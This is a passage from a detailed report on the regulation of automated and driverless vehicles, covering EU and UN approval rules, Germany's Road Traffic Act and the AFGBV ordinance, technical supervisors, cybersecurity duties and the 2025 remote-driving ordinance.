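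**Credibility of virtual testing.** A manufacturer can simulate thousands of near-collisions that it could never stage safely, but the results are unreliable if the simulation is easier than real driving. For example, a car can pass every simulated wet-weather test and fail on the road if the simulated rain does not blur its cameras as real rain does. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must compare its simulation with physical measurements, find the inputs that affect the result most, estimate the uncertainty and allow a safety margin for it. It must record this in a "simulation handbook", and the authority may run its own physical tests.

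A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it replaces a single pass-or-fail measure of performance. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the taxi can handle unlit pedestrian crossings, and support this with track tests using dummies in dark clothing, simulations that vary the pedestrian's speed and distance, records from test drives at night, and an analysis of what happens if one sensor fails. The examiner then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether the manufacturer has left out a difficult case, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

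In October Britain reported that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision on how examiners should assess them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. It asked the drafting group whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section.

The vehicle must store data about safety-related events so that investigators can reconstruct them. The EU's list, for example, includes activation of the system, collisions, emergency manoeuvres and requests to a remote operator, each recorded with the time, position and software version. The EU recommends storage for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

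Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences once vehicles are in service. The British paper of October calls the definition of "critical occurrence" logically inconsistent, and the Commission wants objective thresholds, such as one based on the change in a vehicle's speed during impact. Until the drafters settle this, companies could report the same kind of crash differently, and regulators would have trouble comparing the reports.

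### A competent and careful human driver

The UN regulation measures safety against a "competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than a comparison with average traffic, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The EU standard is somewhere between the two. It compares the vehicle with manual driving in general, but manufacturers must take account of data on competent and careful drivers where such data exist.

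The careful-driver benchmark does not define which collisions such a driver could have prevented. If a child runs out from behind a van and the taxi hits her at 15 km/h, it is unclear whether a careful driver would have stopped in time or already have slowed down at the sight of the van. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* describes which collisions such a driver can prevent as an important topic for research, so regulators adopted the benchmark before anyone had fully measured it.

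GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) includes a British proposal from May for the explanatory text. The manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the benchmark, taking account of national differences, and could choose its approach. It could model a reference driver with a set reaction time and braking force, and compare the system with that driver crash by crash. Or it could show that the system behaves as a good driver would, for example by slowing down near parked vans. The two methods can give different results for the same crash. A reference driver already travelling at the taxi's speed might also have hit the child, while a behavioural test would count the speed itself as the mistake. Britain has also debated this benchmark in connection with the 2024 Act.

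The EU and UN rules leave much else to national law, including who may run a driverless taxi service, who counts as the driver and who compensates people injured in a crash. The EU text expressly leaves member states free to regulate the movement of these vehicles in traffic and the safety of local transport services that use them. The UN rules also contain little on remote support. A British paper from October sorts the terms into four groups: remote deactivation, fleet monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. It suggests that new requirements might be needed for cases in which expected remote help does not reach the vehicle.

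### Approval as a continuing test

Magnus Eriksson argued in 2026 that rules of this kind never resolve the uncertainty about a driving system before it goes on sale, and that they turn public roads into a continuing test. The wording of the EU rulebook supports his argument. A manufacturer that departs from the listed test parameters must support the assumptions it used instead with in-service monitoring data, which come from vehicles driving among the public.

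To be 95% confident that a system kills fewer than one person per ten million hours, a company would need about thirty million hours without a death. A hundred test vehicles running twenty hours a day would take roughly forty years to reach that, and the software would have changed many times by then. Even 1,500 vehicles, a full year's quota for one type, would need almost three years. Manufacturers therefore also rely on simulation and scenario tests, so much depends on whether the simulation is credible.

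Regulators do not really deny this. They accept monitoring after approval because they see no test that would make it unnecessary. The Commission requires a documented safety argument on top of tests because the systems are complex, and it expects manufacturers to deal with worn sensors and new traffic situations over the vehicle's life. Updates are another reason for monitoring, since according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) they change a system's behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track. A Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) links occurrence reports to analysis, system updates and improvement, so regulators want the reports partly to improve the cars. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the June rules the beginning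 of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

Regulators also hope to learn from near misses before anyone is hurt. The Commission presented research that used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. These measurements are useful, but regulators cannot assume they will work as warning signs for every driving system.

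Eriksson's description therefore seems right, but it is harder to say whether it amounts to an objection. A fault in driving software affects the whole fleet, whereas the bad habit of a novice driver, who also goes onto public roads after a short test, affects one car. The pedestrians around the fleet also never agreed to take part. If a continuing test is unavoidable, regulators can still limit its size and stop it when it goes badly. The EU's cap limits its size, whatever the cap's original purpose, and starting the relaxation with slow cars in car parks is sensible. The UN regulation's summaries describe no comparable limit on numbers, so a country that wants one would have to set it in its own law.

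Pressure to lighten the checks further is growing. In October the Netherlands suggested auditing how companies manage AI, partly to avoid re-approving every model update. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. These systems adapt flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but investigators may be unable to find out why one of them crashed. That would make a monitoring regime much less useful, because it depends on finding the cause and correcting it.

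### How Australia, Britain and Germany plan to use the UN regulation

Australia took part in the drafting, but its delegate reminded the working party in January that Australia issues no type approvals. Its planned national road vehicle standard will adopt a regulation based largely on audits and arguments, so Australia will need either its own experts to judge safety cases or a way to rely on approvals issued abroad. The drafting group discussed Australia's proposed framework at its October meeting in Sydney.

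Britain intends to use the regulation in its type approval scheme, separately from authorisation under the 2024 Act. It is also exploring with the Vehicle Certification Agency whether a driving system could be approved as a "separate technical unit", independently of any particular car. A software company could then pass one assessment and sell to several carmakers. The British paper lists the drawbacks: the requirements are hard to split, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

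The regulation will apply in Germany through EU law. EU type approval incorporates UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to the EU's own rules (European Commission, 2025). The Commission has already begun aligning Regulation 2022/1426 with the UN's definitions. The roughly ninety older UN regulations that the World Forum amended in June may matter just as much for driverless taxis. If a car without a steering wheel can meet the ordinary rules, it no longer needs the exemptions that come with the 1,500 limit. Until then, manufacturers of driverless vehicles can also use Germany's own national approval.

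## Germany: three approvals and a technical supervisor

Parliament added Germany's rules for automated driving to the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) in two stages. The June 2017 amendments, sections 1a to 1c, allow a driver to turn away from the road while the car drives, as long as the driver can take over again. The July 2021 amendments, sections 1d to 1l, allow a vehicle to drive with no driver, but only inside an operating area that an authority has approved. A 2022 ordinance, the AFGBV, contains the detailed procedure. The justice ministry's website, Gesetze im Internet, carries both texts, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909) and *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), with amendments up to 12 May 2026.

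These sections of the Act do not use the SAE levels. The 2017 rules roughly match Level 3 and the 2021 rules Level 4, but German usage of the levels varies. The parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), describes Level 4 as a car with a driver on board and puts the "robot taxi" at Level 5. The legal test is simply whether the vehicle needs a person to drive it.

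### The driver who may look away

Under section 1b, a commuter on the motorway whose car has a Level 3 system designed for dry weather may turn away from the traffic and the controls and answer her emails. She must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the car prompts her. She must also take over if she notices, or obvious circumstances ought to make her notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. If snow starts to fall, she must therefore take over even if the car gives no warning.

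The Act does not list what she may do in the meantime. She may probably deal with emails but may not sleep, and the wording gives courts wide discretion over activities between the two.

She also remains the driver. Section 1a treats anyone who switches on the system and uses it to control the car as the driver, even with their hands off the wheel, so the rules on licences and alcohol still apply to her. The car must let her override the system at any time and must warn her early enough to take over. It must also alert her if she uses the system in a way that contradicts the manufacturer's description. The law permits the function only for its intended use, so the manufacturer's description in effect sets part of her duties.

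A Level 3 car needs no approval for particular roads. Its system must comply with an international rule that applies in Germany, such as UN Regulation 157, or have an EU approval under the exemption for new technology. Some cars leave the factory with a function that no such rule covers yet. The keeper may have this function activated only after the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA) has approved it.

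Until May 2026, German law used the term "highly or fully automated" driving, so a car could be "fully automated" and still need a driver. The government changed the term to "automated" because the old one no longer fitted international standards, according to its bill, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

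### What a driverless vehicle must do by itself

Suppose a city's transport company wants to run eight driverless shuttles between the railway station and a hospital. Section 1e lists what the shuttles' equipment must be able to do. Above all, it must handle the driving in their operating area without a driver stepping in or the technical supervisor watching all the time.

The shuttle must recognise its limits. If it reaches one, develops a fault that impairs the automated driving or comes to the edge of its approved area, it must enter a minimal-risk state, meaning a safe stop with its hazard lights on. It must do the same if the radio link fails or someone gains unauthorised access to the link. Passengers and the supervisor must be able to switch off the automated driving at any time, which also brings the shuttle to a safe stop.

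Now a delivery van blocks the lane, and the only way past crosses a solid white line. The shuttle may not cross the line on its own, because that would break a traffic rule. It must stop and send the human supervisor a possible manoeuvre, with the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor can assess the situation from the data and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic, the supervisor must release it. The shuttle then drives round the van by itself.

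The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre when something else, such as an unfamiliar obstacle, prevents the shuttle from continuing on its own. The shuttle must check the instruction and, if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, go into the minimal-risk state instead. The supervisor never steers the shuttle, and a separate ordinance covers remote driving.

Under the AFGBV, the shuttle must keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds at a junction where other traffic has priority. A car at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in that time, so the shuttle has to wait if a car at that speed is any closer. The manufacturer may use other values if it justifies them with a documented safety assessment. When predicting how other vehicles will move, the software must assume that they can brake at up to 10 m/s², about the hardest stop a good car can manage on a dry road.

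### Choosing between harms

The shuttle must also have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harm and can only choose what to harm, it must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. A shuttle that cannot stop in time must therefore hit a parked car rather than a cyclist. If only human lives are at stake, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics, so it may not use age to choose between an old man and a child.

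This rule originated with an Ethics Commission that the federal transport ministry set up in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The commission published twenty rules in June 2017. Rule 7 put human life above animals and property, and Rule 9 prohibited distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. By then Parliament had passed the 2017 amendments, which contain no rule on such dilemmas. The 2021 amendments adopted the substance of both rules.

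Section 1e does not include the commission's position on numbers. Rule 9 also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. If the shuttle must hit either one pedestrian or three, it is unclear whether the software may take the number into account, since the size of a group is hardly a personal characteristic. The commission itself thought that nobody could standardise a genuine choice between one life and another in advance.

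The AFGBV also says that if the shuttle could save its passengers only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not protect those people less than its passengers. The EU rulebook has a similar ban. The German rule does not cover the reverse case, so a manufacturer that programmed the shuttle to protect a pedestrian at a passenger's expense would not breach it.

The ban on personal characteristics should be easy to comply with, because the software can leave them out when it chooses between collisions. The ban applies only once the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, so the shuttle may still recognise a child at the kerb and slow down. The AFGBV more or less requires this, since the vehicle must predict how the people around it will behave.

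### The operating permit

The shuttle's manufacturer applies to the KBA for an operating permit (Betriebserlaubnis). Its file must contain:

- a declaration that the vehicle meets the functional requirements, even as its parts age and wear
- the operating manual and a functional description of the vehicle
- a functional safety concept, including an analysis of what happens when something fails
- an IT security concept
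- a catalogue of test scenarios
- evidence that the vehicle can handle conditions that may occur in its area but that nobody can stage in a test

The KBA checks the file and may delegate the examination to a technical service. It picks test scenarios from the manufacturer's catalogue, may introduce artificial faults and may take the vehicle to places it was not designed for. The test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. The AFGBV gives no figure for this, although the EU rulebook has an indicative one. The catalogue is also a weak point, because a manufacturer that has overlooked a situation will not have listed it. The KBA can demand further information, but its examiners must first notice that something is missing.

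The vehicle must have some means for a person to drive it. Driving faster than walking pace requires a driver's seat. Otherwise a remote control is enough, as long as it does not work from more than six metres away. Somebody could, for example, walk beside a broken-down car and guide it onto a trailer. Vehicles without a steering wheel, such as the Tesla Cybercab, could therefore meet the requirement. Tesla wants to build the Cybercab near Berlin, according to Autohaus' *Wo steht Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren?*.

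The AFGBV sets no deadline for the KBA's decision. After granting the permit, the KBA must approve any change to the vehicle before the change goes into use. Read literally, this requirement covers every software update, whereas UN Regulation 156 leaves the first assessment to the manufacturer. The KBA can also demand access to software and algorithms, and must revoke the permit if, among other things, it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. It cannot rule this out for any vehicle, so it will have to interpret the clause sensibly.

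Since May 2026, a manufacturer with a type approval under EU Regulation 2022/1426, or a comparable approval, has not needed the national permit. The KBA also grants such type approvals for small series, according to its *Automated / Fully Automated Driving*. However, the AFGBV's provisions on operating areas and registration still require a KBA permit or an equivalent national permit from another European country. An Act outranks an ordinance, so a state authority ought to accept the EU approval, but the first applicant to rely on one may have to explain why it is sufficient.

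### The operating area

The transport company can now buy the shuttle, but it still needs approval for the area where the shuttle will run. As the keeper, the company defines this operating area itself and applies to the authority its federal state has designated. The federal motorway company decides on applications for motorways and other federally administered trunk roads.

The application must include a digital map of the routes, the purpose and conditions of the service, and the vehicle's permit. The company must declare that it has the necessary staff and equipment, and submit criminal record certificates and driving licence records for the people responsible. It must also prove that the supervisor can deactivate the shuttle and release manoeuvres at any time and anywhere in the area. In practice, the company therefore has to show that the area has mobile coverage. The shuttle will stop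 if it loses the signal, for example in an underpass.

The authority approves the area if four conditions hold:

1. According to its permit, the vehicle can handle the driving there.
2. The roads meet the vehicle's technical requirements.
3. The service does not impair traffic or endanger people significantly beyond the risk that local traffic already poses.
4. No other public interest, such as protection from noise and pollution, stands in the way.

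It must consult the municipality. If a route crosses a state border, each state decides on its own stretch after hearing the other. A shuttle across the Danube from Ulm in Baden-Württemberg to Neu-Ulm in Bavaria would need a decision from both. One approval can cover all eight shuttles if their designs are identical. The AFGBV sets no deadline for this decision either.

The authority can add conditions at any time, such as an initial period without passengers. If roadworks change the route, it can suspend the approval until the company shows that the shuttles can still run safely. If a shuttle drives itself outside the approved area, the authority must revoke the approval. A legal challenge does not postpone the revocation, so the shuttles would be out of service during the case.

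Authorities have had little practice with this procedure. The KBA, the state of Baden-Württemberg and the associations of carmakers, transport operators and TÜV inspection bodies once simulated it, but left out the real drive because they had no vehicle. A follow-up project from April 2026 was meant to cover the drive, according to *Simulationsprojekt Überprüfung einer Realfahrt im Rahmen der Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung* (2026), a document in the Lobbyregister, the parliament's register of lobbyists. On 9 June the TÜV association rehearsed such a drive in Berlin with EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich, according to Auto Bild's *So macht ein Robotaxi den Führerschein* (2026).

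### Registration

Once the company has both approvals and motor liability insurance, it can register the shuttles at the vehicle registration office. The office records the permit and the area approval in each shuttle's registration certificate, so a police officer can see from it that the shuttle may drive itself only in an approved area.

The registration depends on the area approval. If the company sells a shuttle to an operator in another city, the buyer needs its own area approval before the office will register the shuttle in the buyer's name. If the approval lapses, the keeper must take the vehicle out of service at once.

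Carrying paying passengers requires another permit under passenger transport law (Kizilirmak, 2026, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*). A commercial robotaxi service therefore needs four approvals, and only the first concerns the technology alone.

### The technical supervisor

The technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht) must be a natural person, not a company. The vehicle's keeper can take the role or appoint someone else. The supervisor needs a degree or a state-certified technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. A candidate with more than three penalty points counts as unreliable, whereas ordinary drivers lose their licence at eight points.

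These requirements are high for a job that consists largely of watching a screen and deciding, for example, whether a shuttle may drive round a van. The AFGBV eases them by letting the supervisor use assistants, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of an engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train the assistants at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Section 14, which contains these requirements, sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, although the cost of a service will depend heavily on that number.

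When a shuttle enters the minimal-risk state, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take the steps needed to keep traffic safe. Before letting the shuttle continue, the supervisor must find out why it stopped and whether it needed to, and record the result. If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the shuttle until the defect is fixed. If the stationary shuttle endangers traffic, the company must remove it from the road at once, and the investigation follows later, using the stored data.

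### The keeper's checks

The transport company must make sure that the supervisor's work is done, provide the control room and maintain the shuttles. It must also ensure compliance with traffic rules unrelated to driving, one of the tasks a driver would otherwise handle.

Every day before service, somebody must take each shuttle on a test drive and then check the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and safety systems. Each shuttle also needs a full inspection according to the manual every 90 days, and the company must document all defects and repairs. The official roadworthiness test is due after six months, compared with three years for a new private car.

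The people responsible for this work must be master mechanics, or engineers or technicians with at least three years in the motor sector, and they need the manufacturer's training. That is a lot of qualified staff for eight shuttles on one route. A large fleet can spread the cost more easily, which may be one reason the rules burden small municipal services most, although the 2021 layer seems to suit those services best.

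### The data and who may see it

Section 1g requires the keeper to store thirteen kinds of data, including the vehicle's position, speed and acceleration, the times when automated driving was on, the software version, the weather, the quality of the network connection and any commands received from outside the vehicle. The keeper must store the data whenever there is an intervention by the supervisor, a crash or near-crash, an unplanned lane change or swerve, or a disruption to the service. The manufacturer must build the vehicle so that the keeper can store this data.

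The KBA can demand the data to monitor safety, and the state authority can do so to check whether the operating area is still suitable. Both must delete the data when they no longer need it, and at the latest three years after the vehicle goes out of service. The KBA may pass non-personal data to universities, research institutes and public authorities for purposes that include accident research.

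If a shuttle hits a cyclist on the hospital route, section 1g of the Act lets her demand from the transport company the stored data she needs for her claim. This helps her a great deal, although she is claiming against the same company that must hand over the evidence. Section 15 of the AFGBV confuses matters by reserving the stored data for the KBA and the competent authority, but here too the Act should prevail.

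### Testing without regular service

The federal government intended the 2021 rules to move driverless vehicles from testing into regular operation, according to its bill (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*). Its 2024 strategy, *Die Zukunft fährt autonom*, called them the first of their kind in the world. In September 2026 Kizilirmak found that Level 4 services in Germany were still mostly being tested or piloted, while the United States and China had more than 8,000 commercial robotaxis in over 20 cities. Level 3 cars had reached series production, but few were available in Germany.

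Testing follows a separate and much shorter route. The keeper applies to the KBA for a test permit, which normally lasts up to four years. The KBA must extend it by two years at a time if the conditions still hold and the tests have gone well. No state authority has to approve an operating area, and the KBA has to consult the state only if it wants to restrict the tests to a particular area. A reliable person must monitor the vehicle constantly, and for driverless systems the technical supervisor must be on site. The KBA publishes a list of these permits and updates it regularly. The Chinese company Momenta holds a permit that covers urban roads throughout Germany, according to aeemobility's *Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*. Momenta plans to test in Munich with Uber.

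A company can thus test throughout the country with one federal decision, but it needs a state's approval for each area where it wants to offer a regular service. It is therefore not surprising that tests have spread faster than services.

Kizilirmak regards the delay as an understandable result of a deliberate choice to put testing and proof of safety before rapid growth. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), however, the digital industry association Bitkom complains that the step from testing to regular operation has stalled while other countries move ahead. It wants rules that are more practical and cheaper to apply. Bitkom represents companies that would benefit from such changes, but the president of the KBA also sees room for simplification.

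Paperwork is probably not the whole explanation, because an authority can only approve a shuttle that someone has submitted. When the authorities and associations wanted to rehearse the area approval, they lacked a vehicle.

The test rules are also difficult for unusual designs to meet. Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, described a modular vehicle whose drive unit has no driver's seat. A test permit requires that somebody on site can override the system. The KBA can waive many other requirements for tests, but not this one or the others in its section. Fischer proposed adding a driver's seat for the tests and seeking an exemption from the state authorities, which makes the project dependent on each state's decision.

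In September 2026 Waymo nevertheless announced test drives in Munich and a public service towards the end of 2027. The technology tested in Berlin could be in use from 2028, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* (2026).

### The reforms of 2026

The May 2026 amendments changed little for driverless services apart from opening the EU route. They came late because an earlier version of the bill lapsed at the end of the previous parliament.

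At the parliamentary hearing in February, the KBA's president, Damm (2026), supported the bill in his *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes*. He also called for simpler rules to speed up the approval of vehicles and operating areas, and for adapting the rules on driving and rest times, which make little sense for a lorry without a driver.

Audi asks for rules that apply across all the states and for an affordable area approval, according to its entry in Lobbyregister's *Unterstützung der Möglichkeit, autonome Fahrzeuge zuzulassen* (2024), updated in June 2026. The company MOTOR Ai registered in April to lobby on a revision of both the 2021 rules and the ordinance, as Lobbyregister's *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2026) shows. Neither company's lobbying has changed the law, so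 a transport company whose route crosses a state border still needs approval from both states.

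## Germany: security duties and remote driving

The city's eight shuttles between the station and the hospital depend on a radio link. The technical supervisor uses it to switch off a shuttle, release a manoeuvre or talk to the passengers, and an intruder on the link might try to do the same. For driverless vehicles, German law therefore adds security duties to those in UN Regulation 155, the international cybersecurity rule. Since December 2025, German law has also allowed a person in a control room to steer a vehicle, which makes the link even more important.

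### What the manufacturer must prove and report

Section 1f(3) of the Road Traffic Act, as published on Gesetze im Internet, gives the manufacturer of a driverless vehicle six duties, four of which concern security.

The manufacturer must prove that the vehicle's electronics, and any electronics connected to the vehicle, are secure against attack. This duty lasts throughout development and operation. Regulation 155 also covers a vehicle's whole life, but under it the manufacturer deals only with the authorities that certify the manufacturer and approve its vehicles. In Germany, the manufacturer must satisfy both the KBA and the authority that approved the operating area. The German duty to secure connected electronics seems wide enough to include the control room, which would close the gap that Britain has pointed out in Regulation 155. This is an awkward solution, however, because the manufacturer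 would have to vouch for equipment that the transport company installs and runs.

The manufacturer must also carry out a risk assessment, explain how it did so, and show that it has protected the vehicle's critical parts against the dangers it found. This adds little to Regulation 155 except the area authority's right to the evidence.

The third item is proof of a radio link secure enough for autonomous driving. A German driverless vehicle cannot operate without a connection. Regulation 155 covers attacks on any connections a car has, but does not require it to have one.

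A manufacturer that detects manipulation of the vehicle or of connected electronics must immediately tell the KBA and the area authority, and take the necessary measures. The Act specifically mentions unauthorised access to the vehicle's radio links. In German law, "immediately" (*unverzüglich*) means without culpable delay, so the manufacturer may take only the time it needs to confirm its suspicion. It therefore cannot wait for the annual report under Regulation 155.

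Only manipulation triggers the reporting duty, so a flaw that nobody has exploited does not. If a researcher found the hatchback's modem flaw in a shuttle and reported it privately, the manufacturer would face only the vaguer deadlines of Regulation 155. The reporting duty does not cover warning the transport company, although the "necessary measures" would usually include that. The AFGBV's list of finable offences includes withholding documents from the KBA but not reporting an attack late. The KBA's stronger sanction is revoking the operating permit, which it must do if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

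### Security in the AFGBV

The AFGBV, also on Gesetze im Internet, turns these duties into requirements that the KBA can check. Its first annex adopts Regulation 155 in whatever version currently applies, so amendments made in Geneva apply to German driverless vehicles without a new ordinance. The annex leaves out the parts on scope, applications and approval marks, and the procedure for national authorities to comment on each other's methods.

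The annex then adds several rules of its own:

- The vehicle must be able to receive data safely from outside sources such as servers, external sensors and smartphones. The manufacturer must base the protection on a threat analysis and ensure the integrity, authenticity and availability of the data.
- Incoming data should pass through one secure control unit that acts as a gateway to the vehicle's internal networks. This is a recommendation.
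- The manufacturer must encrypt the radio links using open, established standards. The annex gives TLS 1.3 as an example, a current version of the protocol that also protects websites.
- The data recorder needs access controls and encryption that follow the technical guidelines of the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).
- The security concept must meet EU data protection law and include an assessment of the effects on people's privacy.

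The KBA must involve the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, when it examines a manufacturer's security concept and when it assesses the security of vehicles already on the market. The BSI also has a say in the design of the data recorder. The KBA still makes the decision, and a data protection authority checks the privacy part separately. To check whether a vehicle was built as the concept describes, the KBA examines one that the manufacturer must lend it free of charge. It may limit itself to samples.

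This examination is part of the national permit procedure. A manufacturer that uses EU type approval, as the Act has allowed since May 2026, still needs approval under Regulation 155, but the KBA's joint examination with the BSI seems not to apply. The duties in section 1f(3) apply under both routes.

The transport company provides the supervisor's rooms and computers. The AFGBV requires these to be "suitable" but sets no separate security standard for them. The manufacturer must give the company the documentation of the security concept when it hands over the shuttles. The company can then see which assumptions the manufacturer made about the control room, but must also keep this sensitive documentation safe.

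### When the link fails

The rule that a shuttle must stop if its link fails or an intruder gains access protects passengers but also gives attackers a simple way to disrupt the service. Encryption prevents outsiders from reading or forging messages but not from blocking them, so one person with a jamming transmitter near the station could stop every passing shuttle.

It is hard to see a better rule for a vehicle that the law does not allow to drive unsupervised. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by, for example, using two mobile networks and choosing stopping places carefully. The Act requires a "sufficiently stable" link but gives no figure for delay or bandwidth. The keeper must record both, so the KBA can at least check the connection quality after a stop.

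### Steering from a control room

Germany's remote driving ordinance, the *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (StVFernLV), took effect on 1 December 2025. It expires on 30 November 2030 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). Until the end of 2026, companies can still obtain individual exemptions under the older vehicle rules instead.

A car-sharing company could deliver empty cars to its customers by having an employee drive them through the streets from a control station with screens, a steering wheel and pedals. The employee is legally the driver whenever they are steering or should be. The station must stay in one place while in use, and both the employee and the equipment must be in Germany. The employee may drive only one vehicle at a time and may not transport dangerous goods.

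Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years without a break, and meet the medical standards for drivers who carry passengers. They need training in matters such as signal delay and the nausea that screens can cause. They take a breath test before each shift. During the drive, the station checks that they are present and attentive, and the car must stop if they leave the seat or ignore warnings.

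The company needs two approvals. As the keeper, it applies to the KBA for an operating permit for each car, though one application can cover any number of identical cars. The state authority then approves the operating area. The company must show mobile coverage and bandwidth along the roads in its application, and the authority must examine tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings. The company must also commission independent research into the effects on traffic and on the remote drivers, with a final report after 36 months. The KBA must revoke the permit if the company abandons the research.

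Remote driving has a speed limit of 80 km/h, and the total delay in the link is normally limited to 0.2 seconds. This delay is the time a camera image takes to reach the driver's screen plus the time a steering or braking command takes to reach the car. At 80 km/h, a car travels 4.4 metres in 0.2 seconds, in addition to the 22 metres it travels if the driver takes a second to react.

A longer delay is allowed if the car slows down. The system calculates an adjusted speed at which the car travels no further during the delay than it would have done in 0.2 seconds:

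adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 / measured delay

If the delay rises to 0.25 seconds at 80 km/h, the adjusted speed is 64 km/h. If the delay is still 0.25 seconds when the car reaches that speed, the system recalculates from 64 km/h and gets 51 km/h, then 41 km/h. The car must keep slowing for as long as the connection stays poor. The remote driver has to do the braking, so the rule depends on the driver responding to the warning.

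If the connection breaks altogether or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the car must stop safely by itself. The ordinance accepts a simpler automatic system for this than a Level 3 car needs. Passengers and the remote driver each have an emergency stop button.

The security rules are stricter than those in the AFGBV. The car and the control station must prove their identity to each other with electronic certificates issued by a body that meets a BSI guideline. The remote driver logs in with a personal key. The car's store of cryptographic keys should have a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing IT security. The company's security concept must cover its staff, premises and organisation as well as the technology.

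### Remote drivers and technical supervisors

The law treats the two jobs very differently, although both involve a person in a control room with a view from the vehicle's cameras.

| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Deactivates the vehicle, releases or specifies manoeuvres | Steers, accelerates and brakes |
| Driver in law | No | Yes |
| Vehicles at a time | No fixed limit | One |
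| Main qualification | Engineering or technician's qualification | Three years' driving licence and special training |
| Relationship with the keeper | The keeper or a person the keeper appoints | Employee of the keeper |
| Location | No rule in the AFGBV | Germany |
| Applicant for the vehicle permit | Manufacturer | Keeper |
| Delay in the link | No figure | 0.2 seconds, or a lower speed |
| Data after a lost connection | Keeper stores it, KBA can demand it | Keeper must send it to the KBA immediately |

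The different security rules make sense because an intruder could do more damage with a remotely driven car than with a shuttle. A shuttle must reject dangerous instructions, but a remotely driven car largely follows its remote controls, apart from its emergency braking.

A supervisor cannot simply drive a stuck shuttle from the control room. After a defect, the person who drives it must be on board or within six metres of it. A company that wants to drive its shuttles remotely also needs the approvals under the StVFernLV and staff who qualify as remote drivers. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's draft *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024) suggested remote driving for an autonomous vehicle that reaches the limit of its operating area. In practice, the company would need a second area approval for the roads beyond that area.

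The ordinance's legal basis is open to challenge. According to *Germany*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, the conference of transport ministers declared in October 2024 that the chosen clause of the Road Traffic Act was unsuitable. The clause permits temporary experiments only if the rules prevent risks to road safety, and the firm questions whether remote driving meets this condition, given the delays and transmission errors.

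Bird & Bird also points to duties that a remote driver cannot carry out in person, such as putting up a warning triangle after a breakdown or waiting at the scene of a crash. The rule that the remote driver must work for the car's keeper creates a commercial problem, because a private owner cannot hire an outside service to drive the car home after a party.

### General cybersecurity laws

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive of 2022, covers organisations in many industries whose failure would harm the public or the economy. Germany implemented it by revising the BSI Act, and the changes took effect in early December 2025. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), many automotive companies are affected, and companies new to the rules had three months from that date to register with the BSI. Affected companies must manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents to the BSI, starting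 with an early warning within 24 hours.

The law distinguishes between "important" and "especially important" entities. Slides by the security company InfoGuard (2026) give the lower threshold as 50 employees, or more than 10 million euros in both turnover and balance sheet total. The VDA, the German carmakers' association, noted that the draft law listed makers of motor vehicles and parts as important entities. It also asked for a guarantee that ethical hackers would not face prosecution for authorised tests.

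It is less clear whether the law covers the operator of the shuttles. The directive includes road transport, but only road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems. A bus company does not qualify merely by running buses, though one that steers a driverless fleet through a networked control room might count as an operator of such a system. According to the law firm SZA (2026), operators of critical installations in the transport sector always count as especially important entities. A service with eight shuttles would hardly be a critical installation, however.

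The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It exempts products covered by the EU regulation that makes UN Regulation 155 compulsory for cars, so it does not apply to the shuttle itself.

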